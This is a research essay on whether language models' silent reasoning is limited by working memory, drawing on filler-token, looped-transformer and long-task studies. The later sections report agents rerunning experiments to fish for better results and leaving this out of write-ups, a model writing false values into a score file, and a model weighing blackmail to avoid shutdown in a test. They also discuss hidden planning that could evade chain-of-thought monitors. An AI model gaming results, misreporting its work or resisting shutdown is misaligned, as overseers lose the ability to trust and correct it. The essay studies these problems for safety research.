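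The guarantee still applies only to impossibly long prompts, and the proof relies on each position being able to read only earlier positions. Chen and colleagues show that a transformer reading in both directions would need only about $\log L$ layers for the same task.

Neither theorem helps the capacity view explain failures on short problems. Seven whole numbers between −99 and 99 take about 54 bits, roughly a thousandth of what the heads in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B could in theory carry to a single position. The actual capacity must be much lower, because a weighted average is a poor way to encode a list, as Peng and colleagues point out. The bit count also doesn't show how many separate values later layers could use.

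### Adding room without adding layers

Researchers have also changed the amount of room or the number of steps directly. They can put meaningless text or extra copies of the question before the answer, run a model's layers more than once, or let the model pass vectors to itself instead of words. Most of these changes add more than one thing:

| Change | Extra vectors to hold information | Extra successive steps |
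|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text before the answer | Yes | No |
| Extra copies of the question | Yes | No |
| Running the same layers repeatedly | Usually | Yes |
| Feeding a vector back as the next input | Yes | Yes |

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or "1 2 3" and so on, that is the same for every question and so contains no information about the answer. But the model computes a vector for each filler token at every layer, and attention can add information from the question to these vectors. Filler therefore provides more storage and parallel computation, but no more serial steps, because information still moves only upward through the layers.

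Early results were mostly negative. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Jacob Pfau and colleagues, reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests when given filler. Small transformers could learn to use it, but only with special training on problems they could solve in parallel. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would fail too, and some larger models later did benefit from filler.

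In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested newer models that had no special training with filler tokens. One problem set was randomly generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, which the models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Question once | Question, then counting to 100 | Ten copies of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
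| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

The type of filler made little difference. On competition problems, Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with lorem ipsum placeholder text. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, with a large drop on the arithmetic problems when filler was added. The cause is unclear, because the same model gained so much from repeated questions.

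These gains are hard to explain on a strict serial-depth view, because the models had no extra layers. But extra positions might allow shortcuts that need fewer steps. In the first copy of a question, the opening words can't attend to anything that comes later. In the second copy they can attend to the whole question, which gives the model something like the two-way reading that makes Chen and colleagues' task so much easier. Most of the benefit came from the second copy. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.2% with one copy to 55.1% with two, but only to 60.4% with ten, and forty copies brought no further improvement. A simple shortage of storage would not obviously produce this pattern.

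Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they used filler. Their tasks differ in how many values a model has to retrieve and how long a chain it has to follow, so they resemble parts of the two-by-two test. DeepSeek V3's best results were:

| Task | Example | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% | 72% |
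| Add two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% | 24% |
| Find a name, then its last letter | The capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | *ab* = 51, *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and so on | 31% | 61% |

Filler helped DeepSeek V3 much less with two facts than with one, whereas it should have helped more if room were the main limit. Kimi K2 did gain more on two facts, from 27% to 36%. The chain of equations gained the most from filler, although it should have gained little if the number of layers were the main limit. Kimi K2's accuracy on that task also doubled, from 18% to 36%.

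Brauer and colleagues found no sign that the models had discovered a shorter route through the equations. Without filler, the intermediate values all appeared at the answer's position, with later values in later layers. With filler, later values still appeared in later layers, but the values were spread across the extra positions. So DeepSeek V3 apparently had enough layers for many of the chains that it got wrong without filler. Filler may have helped by giving the model more room for intermediate values, or by giving it a better chance of finding the right equation in the prompt, as proponents of the control view would emphasise.

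The models used what they held at these positions. Brauer and colleagues copied the activity at the filler positions from one problem into another that had the same given number but a different fact. The first problem's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. In the task with two facts, the model mostly held the two values at different filler positions. Copying only the 12 positions where the first value was easiest to read had 93% of the effect of copying all of them.

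In the two-fact problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with filler, both facts appeared in its activity, followed by their sum in the last layers. In the problems it got wrong, both facts were usually still there, but the sum was missing. In these cases the model had retrieved and kept both numbers but failed to add them, which is hard to reconcile with a store that overflows at two items. A defender of the capacity view could reply that the numbers were at different positions and the model never brought them together. The limit would then be on combining items, which is closer to Oberauer's account of human working memory than to a shortage of slots.

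Filler can also help for reasons unrelated to working on the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found one setting where the benefit remained even when the filler could not attend to the question. A gain from filler is therefore not enough to show that a model was short of working memory.

### Adding steps with the same weights

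A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Looping adds serial steps without adding parameters or widening the residual stream, so it tests the serial-depth view fairly directly.

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to answer without written steps. They compared one layer run once, the same layer run several times, and an ordinary model with several different layers.

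| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| Follow 32 hops through a string of letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Solve maths problems written in symbols | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

Guessing would score about 25% on the hops and 14% on the maths problems.

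These effects are large. Extra steps took a one-layer model from complete failure to near-perfect accuracy on sums of 32 numbers, while its width stayed the same. The number of items in a problem is therefore a poor guide to what limits a model. The limit on the word-and-number sums could also be serial steps rather than storage.

The results on language bear more directly on the gap between fluency and reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text and compared a 24-layer model with about a billion parameters to models that looped fewer layers to reach the same total depth. The looped models were worse at predicting text and at tasks that rely on memorised facts. On reasoning tasks they came much closer to the full model, and sometimes beat it with a fraction of its parameters.

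*From Growing to Looping* (2026) found a similar pattern. Looped models improved most over ordinary models with the same number of parameters on questions about a supplied passage, maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks. Compared with ordinary models of the same depth, they usually did worse on knowledge and general language modelling, but some did better on the simple reasoning tasks.

So fluency and reasoning seem to depend on different resources. Predicting text well takes many parameters, presumably because a model has to store a lot of knowledge about words and the world, whereas reasoning depends more on how many steps the model can take. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) estimates that, for text prediction, running a block $r$ times is worth about $r^{0.46}$ different blocks, so running it four times is worth slightly less than two blocks. This supports the serial-depth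 view, which can explain how a model might write well and reason badly without assuming a small internal store.

The approach also works in somewhat larger models. Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), it improved on reasoning tests when it ran up to 50 loops, which took as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping's team report dramatic gains but call the model a proof of concept, since they trained only one at that scale. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes Ouro, a later family of looped models that went through the full modern training process and matched the performance of ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters.

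However, looping doesn't perfectly isolate steps. *LoopCoder-v2* explains that the usual software stores separate attention data for every layer in every loop. A model that runs 50 loops therefore gives later tokens far more stored information to read than a model that runs one. A proponent of the capacity view could credit some of the improvement to this extra storage. The best reply would be an experiment that discards or overwrites the data from earlier loops, so that the number of steps grows but the storage doesn't.

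Practice is another possible explanation, because a model that trains with many loops also learns how to use them. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers report the number of reasoning hops and the number of loops separately for training and for testing. It describes an experiment in which Kohli and colleagues varied the number of loops while keeping the range of hops in training the same. The problems were artificial, however, and according to the survey, the results may not carry over to reasoning in ordinary language.

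### Passing vectors instead of words

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token carries very little information. DeepSeek V3 chooses from about 129,000 tokens, so each one can convey at most 17 bits. The vector that produced the token has about 7,000 numbers, which take up over 100,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model can still use the vectors from earlier positions through attention, but only the token is fed back into the first layer.

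Shibo Hao and colleagues tried to remove this bottleneck with a method called Coconut. The model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word, and repeats this several times before answering. Each repetition takes another forward pass, so Coconut gives the model more steps and also lets more information pass between them. An improvement over direct answers could come from either change. Comparing Coconut with written reasoning of the same number of steps would be more useful, because the main difference would then be how much information passes between steps.

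Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, took a different approach. They added blocks of special tokens after the question, which they call memory blocks, and trained the model to use them in two stages:

1. After each block, the model learns to predict the next step of a written solution. It can read the question and the blocks so far, but not the earlier written steps, so it has to keep any intermediate results in the blocks.
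2. The written steps disappear, and the model learns to predict the final answer after every block, with more weight on the later blocks.

The blocks are fixed, so the model can process them in a single forward pass. Like filler, they add room and parallel computation but no depth. On school maths problems, versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 trained this way matched or beat existing methods of reasoning with vectors, including those that produce the vectors one at a time.

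If this result holds up, it is some of the better evidence for the capacity view. It suggests that, for small models on problems of this length, extra space for intermediate results can be as useful as extra passes through the layers. But the benefit may not come from the added space, despite the name "working memory", because the first stage of training also gives the model detailed practice at producing intermediate results silently, which ordinary training rarely does. Separating the two would require a comparison with a model that had the same practice but no memory blocks. The result also doesn't extend to much longer chains, where a single forward pass should eventually run out of layers.

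### Testing the size of the workspace

All these methods change how much a model can store or compute in total, not the size of a shared workspace in particular. The most direct test of the capacity view would be to measure workspace size in many models with the same depth and training, and see whether it predicts how well they reason silently.

Released models are poorly suited to this because they differ in too many ways at once. Researchers would have to train models with the same number of layers and the same data but different widths. They could use smaller MLPs in the wider models to keep the number of parameters roughly equal. They should measure the workspace by how many unrelated intermediate results a model can keep available at once when it needs all of them for the answer. Width alone wouldn't be a good measure, since a wider model might not use the extra space to hold intermediate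 results.

Elie's project on open models comes close to one part of this, with an experiment on how the lens's "capacity" changes with scale. But because of what "capacity" measures here, even a strong relationship between it and reasoning wouldn't show whether the better models were holding more things at once.

The experiment also needs a good measure of silent reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues offer one possibility in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. They then estimated how long people take on the questions that each model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. Across models, the estimates have doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere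 from 167 to 691 days.

This convenient summary mixes factual knowledge with several kinds of reasoning, and a three-minute problem might need many items, many steps or both. The box puzzle would be more informative. If workspace size is what matters, models with larger workspaces should do better mainly when more people are following notes, and their advantage should remain after allowing for how well each model adds numbers it can read in the prompt. If they do better only on longer chains, or equally well on everything, the advantage will need an explanation other than capacity. Researchers could then shrink the workspace in the better models by partial ablation and see whether they start to fail at the same number of people as the others.

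## How much of the gap written reasoning closes

The capacity and serial-depth views both place the limit inside the forward pass, so writing out the steps should relieve it. If either view explains the gap between fluency and reasoning, writing should close most of that gap, and on mathematics it does. The remaining failures, mostly on long or open-ended tasks, look more like problems of control and judgment than a shortage of internal storage.

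### What models could do by late 2026

By late 2026, AI models had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name helped solve some of them before its release and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI has also published new results on open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

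Models can also work for much longer than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take an expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These results rule out a hard internal cap on how difficult a problem a model can solve, but not a small internal store. People can hold only about four items in mind, yet with pen and paper they have written proofs hundreds of pages long. A model could likewise have a tight limit in each forward pass and get around it by writing out its reasoning.

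However much a model can write down, a working-memory limit should still matter when a single step is too complex to split, as Halford and colleagues argue it does for people. The new proofs suggest that much difficult mathematics can be broken into steps that fit into a forward pass. But agents can also run programs, check their results and start again, so their success isn't due to writing alone.

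### Where writing out the steps helps

Early gains from written steps were modest. In Nye and colleagues' scratchpad experiments, writing out steps raised a model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. Later gains were much larger but concentrated in certain subjects. Sprague and colleagues (2025) pooled results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. As Kurtulush recounts, they found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

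Kurtulush's 2026 results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap written reasoning closes. The table shows the net reduction in wrong answers when a model wrote out its steps, as a share of its wrong direct answers.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88% | 69% | 90% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 81% | 61% | 81% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 18% | 8% | 13% |

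Reasoning written out within the direct answers is unlikely to have distorted these figures much, because those answers were limited to 32 tokens on GSM8K and MMLU, and 64 on MATH. An internal limit would predict the contrast between the tests, since writing lets a model record a subtotal it can't hold internally but doesn't supply a fact it never learned. However, the models may have seen many of the MMLU questions in training, which would also leave less room for written reasoning to improve their scores.

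Longer problems had the same effect on MATH as on GSM8K. Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy when answering directly fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more, but with written steps it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%.

This result supports the capacity and serial-depth views, since it could have counted against them, but the control and practice views can also explain it. On the control view, writing helps because it puts the relevant result next to the place where the model needs it. The practice view's explanation, which Zhang and colleagues develop mathematically, is that writing out the steps turns an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. For example, a model that has practised only single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition has never seen 4 × 23, but it can break the problem into steps it has practised. Written reasoning would then help even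 a model with plenty of working memory and plenty of layers.

The failures that survive when a model has room to write are therefore more informative than the gains.

### How small errors add up

A long written solution can go wrong at many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

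Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened earlier, and never recovers from a mistake. It completes two steps with probability $p \times p$, and every further step multiplies this by $p$ again:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

| Steps | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% |

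If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore lets the model complete about ten times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

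Under this formula, a small, constant error rate per step is enough to make a model do well on ten steps and almost always fail on a thousand, so that pattern alone doesn't show that the model has reached a working-memory limit.

Real models don't fit the formula exactly, because it assumes that steps are independent and equally reliable. This assumption can fail in both directions.

Mistakes can make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B one word at a time and asked it to update a running total without reasoning in writing. It was almost perfect on the first word, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would fail that quickly only if it got no more than about 95.5% of steps right, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen from its almost perfect start. When the researchers replaced the history with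 correct totals, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that a longer history lowers accuracy even without earlier mistakes. Wrong totals in the history lowered it further.

Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If a model never makes a mistake on nine tasks out of ten but gets only 90% of the steps right on the tenth, its average reliability is 99% per step. The formula then predicts that it will complete 37% of 100-step tasks, but it will actually complete 90% of them.

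Checking also makes long chains of reasoning more reliable. If a model that gets 99% of steps right catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises to 99.9%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This may partly explain why models have done so well in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can catch a mistake before it spreads.

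Models with built-in reasoning can be very reliable on simple steps. Even if GPT-5 got only half of its 2,176-word sums right, the formula implies about one uncorrected mistake every 3,100 steps. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432 words. Direct answers failed beyond six words, so written reasoning closes nearly all of the gap on this task.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about models failing even when they have room to write out their reasoning concerns the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves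 and adds one, so $n$ disks take $2^n - 1$ moves. Seven disks take 127 moves, ten take 1,023, and fifteen take 32,767.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to models with built-in reasoning. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but collapsed to zero on larger ones. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models' reasoning has fundamental limits.

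Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as its first author. It makes two main objections:

- The largest towers need more moves than the models could write in one reply. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, models could write it.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can solve them, but the scoring counted them as failures.

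Both objections are correct, but they explain only part of the results. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000, yet the models were already failing at that size. They also failed river crossings with three pairs, which can be solved in only eleven moves. Writing a program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out a thousand moves without a mistake.

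Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation for the models' failures on the tower puzzles. They point out that the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong, so the problem was carrying it out. The compounding formula supports this. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right should solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten and only 2% with twelve. The success rate appears to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

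Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in a river crossing. Neither the length of the answer nor a constant error rate explains this difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the larger crossings in training, which is the practice view's explanation.

The Tower of Hanoi may still put some load on internal working memory. A list of moves doesn't show where the disks are now, so a model that writes only the moves has to work out the current position silently or use a rule that doesn't require it. Written steps relieve an internal limit only when they record what the next step requires. Having models write out the full position after every move would show how much of the difficulty comes from tracking it silently. This test would also need newer models, since those in the dispute are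 long out of date.

### Losing track in a long text

Written reasoning moves the memory burden from the forward pass to the text, but models can lose track of things there too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models become less accurate as the text gets longer, even when they can find the information they need. In one study, accuracy fell when the extra text was only blank space.

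Serval tested what fails first by giving Qwen3-8B 400 records, one at a time. The model wrote a line for each without reasoning beforehand. Each line contained a count of the records so far, the record's four-character code and the sum of two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to mark the record as a duplicate instead of giving the sum.

Over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong, and its sums stayed about as accurate as before. But it got worse at recognising duplicates. In the first half, it wrongly marked one new code out of 3,860 as a duplicate, compared with 39 out of 3,740 in the second half. It also missed many repeats from 150 or more records earlier, though it recognised repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier as well as before. The text never took up more than about 60% of the context window. The false alarms look like the interference that Wang and Sun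 found with outdated values.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but the text affected its sums much less. In another experiment, Serval replaced one of the model's counts with a number ten too high, and in every run the model continued from the wrong number. A reminder of the correct count before each message fixed this within two steps.

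The capacity view does not easily explain this result. The model needed only one number, its previous count, and that number was in the text. Adding irrelevant material made the model lose track of the number, and pointing the number out again solved the problem. This is much closer to what the control view predicts. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and it had to answer without reasoning first, so a leading model might keep count without the reminder.

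More recent models also get worse over many steps on harder tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models can write code for 3D worlds in which each event has to cause the next. With 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool) each scored only about a fifth of what they did on short sequences. When GPT-6 Astra worked in OpenAI's Codex tool instead, its score fell less than any other system's. Changing the tool doesn't enlarge the residual stream or add layers, so much of the original decline must have come from how the model organised its work.

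### What still goes wrong in research

Research tasks are a good place to look for the remaining weaknesses, because agents have days to work on them and can write at any length. It helps to distinguish three kinds of failure. In a memory failure, the agent no longer has the information it needs. In a control failure, it has the information but doesn't use it or stick to its plan. In a judgment failure, it misjudges what is worth trying or whether a result is good enough.

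A report that OpenAI published in November 2026 shows how much agents can do without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for research tasks of different lengths:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rates on longer tasks are well above what they would be if agents failed mainly because small mistakes added up at a constant rate. In that case, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, giving about 21% for October and 5% for March. Either the agents recover from many of their mistakes, or the tasks differ in ways that matter more than length.

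The type of task seems to matter. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A general shortage of memory wouldn't obviously produce such a large difference, although the second kind of task may be longer. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not reflect ability alone.

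In October, the research group Epoch AI set a more demanding test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to invent a new way to train a model after its main training. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method, and each could use 3,000 hours of processor time.

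Fable 5 found no improvement. Sol appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

The agents' behaviour shows more about the cause than their scores do, because it shows that they hadn't forgotten what they were doing. When they got stuck, both repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments so that a useless method would eventually look good by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

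Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but abandoned it after several experiments with poor results. Lack of a good idea can't explain these failures, since both models were working from a method that had already succeeded. Abandoning it looks like poor judgment, though a mistake in the code could have made the method look worse than it was. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The results cover only one research problem, however, and Owen and Bye describe them as early.

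Another study gave agents the central questions of research papers that weren't yet public. According to R&D World, one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and couldn't use the remaining 100 or so hours. Both agents could look up their remaining time and money whenever they liked, so a bigger memory wouldn't have helped. When the researchers repeated one experiment with different software around the model, nearly all the same problems came back. Their own account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lists creativity and judgment among the things that agents currently lack.

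Not every failure fits this description. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six AI agents try to produce four machine-learning papers, and three of the attempts failed. The recurring problems included preferring whatever was common in the training data, drifting from the plan when it became hard to carry out, and losing earlier information over long projects. The practice view would predict the first problem and the control view the second. The third is a memory problem, but it concerns what the agents wrote and read, which is a different store from the J-space.

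Models also do poorly on tests of judgment. METR's November update included tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can show similar weaknesses in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

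On the practice view, models have poor judgment because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so models get a lot of practice at proofs and programs and much less at deciding which research question is worth asking. If this is right, judgment should improve as developers find ways to train it, even if the models' internal working memory stays the same size.

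A defender of the capacity view could still reply that judging an argument or a research plan may require weighing many considerations against one another at the same time, a step that can't be split up by writing them in a list. To test this, researchers could ask models to choose between plans that differ in two, four or eight relevant ways, with each difference easy to assess separately. If models chose well with two differences and badly with eight, however much they wrote, that would support the capacity view with evidence that is currently missing.

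## What each view predicts about dangerous planning

Dangerous planning here means working out and following several steps towards a harmful goal, choosing each step for what it makes possible later. Someone who wants to steal a company's files might first take over an employee's account, then use it to reach the right server, and only then copy the files. A model can write a plan like this in its reasoning before it acts. It could also form the plan in its activations and write only the actions. If models have a tight limit on internal working memory, they should have to write complicated plans down, where people could find them.

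### From a limited workspace to readable plans

This reassuring conclusion depends on three premises:

1. A plan complicated enough to cause serious harm requires more than a model can work out silently.
2. A model that follows such a plan therefore has to write part of it down.
3. People, or programs working for them, can read what the model writes and recognise the plan.

The best-known version of the argument is by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They say that when a task is hard enough, a transformer has to use its written reasoning "as a form of working memory". Their reason concerns serial steps, although the phrase sounds like the capacity view. Only text can carry a late layer's result back to the first layer, so their argument would still hold if a model's internal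 store were very large.

They also distinguish two reasons why a model might put a plan in writing. On some tasks it can't finish without writing out its reasoning, which they call necessity. On others it could work silently but tends to write anyway, which they call propensity. Models have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning when they misbehaved, but nobody knows how often they needed to write them. Further training could remove that tendency, so only necessity gives a strong reason to expect that plans will stay in writing.

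Whatever the internal limit is, the first premise doesn't hold in every case, because some harm takes very little planning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, require difficult reasoning. But they leave open whether this is true in general, and they expect more exceptions as people trust models with higher-stakes work. For example, a model with permission to delete a hospital's records could do serious damage in one step.

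### What models plan without writing

Models do plan silently over short distances. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it has already chosen the rhyme word at the start of the line, and the word is in the J-space. When Anthropic's researchers swapped it for another word, the whole line changed. This is a real but small plan, since Claude holds only one item and writes only a few words before using it. Nanda's team failed to reproduce the rhyming result on an open model.

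In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans in two open models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model they had trained on the tasks. They trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in its written reasoning. If the model had worked out the solution in advance, the probe should have succeeded early.

On tasks that need many exact steps, the model's early activity didn't reveal the answer. When the smaller model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence, the probe did about as well as chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then its accuracy rose to over 90%. When the task was to say whether two points were on the same loop, the probe succeeded only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. On simpler tasks, the early activity did carry some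 information about the answer, but Xu and colleagues describe this as a rough gist and not a worked-out plan. They conclude that these models have a "myopic" planning horizon.

This supports the first premise for models of that size. But the probe tested for the answer, and a plan doesn't have to include the answer. Someone who decides to count the digits one by one has a plan before she knows the count. Similarly, a model could silently decide to get access first and copy files later, without working out how to do either. The experiment is better evidence that the models can't silently carry out long procedures than that they can't silently choose one.

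J-space readings give some idea of what a model considers before it writes. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the J-space as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, apparently because it had recognised the scenario as a test. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail under normal conditions, but sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the concepts related to being tested.

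Any attentive reader of those emails would probably think of blackmail too, so the words don't show that the model was planning it. The lens also lists words without the relations between them, and a plan consists largely of relations, such as the order of its steps.

Some other readings are harder to explain as mere understanding of the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 typed false values into a score file, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space. In a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, "secretly" and "deliberately" appeared in the J-space at the start of replies to ordinary programming requests.

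There is also evidence that the contents of the J-space affect how a model behaves. In an experiment described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed related concepts, such as "honest" and "integrity", from the J-space.

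However, a harmful plan might not need the J-space, and so might leave little trace there, if enough training had made it automatic. Claude remained fluent in Spanish after changes to its J-space, presumably because that skill is automatic. The model trained to sabotage code is a partial counterexample, because the telltale words appeared in its J-space despite that training, but it had probably had far less training in sabotage than Claude has had in Spanish.

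### How fast silent reasoning is growing

Whether the first premise is true also depends on the model. Researchers track this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR measures it for agents that can write without a limit. A silent time horizon is the same measure for models that have to answer without writing any steps.

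In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a silent time horizon of about three and a half minutes on competition mathematics, and that the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every nine months. Ward and colleagues used a wider range of tasks and got similar estimates, with a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and a doubling time of about a year.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a very large jump in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI put the silent time horizon for mathematics at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. This is about three doublings, which would have taken around three years at the rate Ward and colleagues found. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

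A second estimate suggests that the jump is real, though its size is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes tests of Astra on 37 benchmarks, ten of which it had practically mastered. Because Astra failed so few questions, the usual calculation for short answers gave an implausible 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the mastered benchmarks instead gave about 9 minutes. The researchers think the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

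| What the model may write | Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.6 minutes |
| Answer only, mathematics | GPT-6 Astra | 30.9 minutes |
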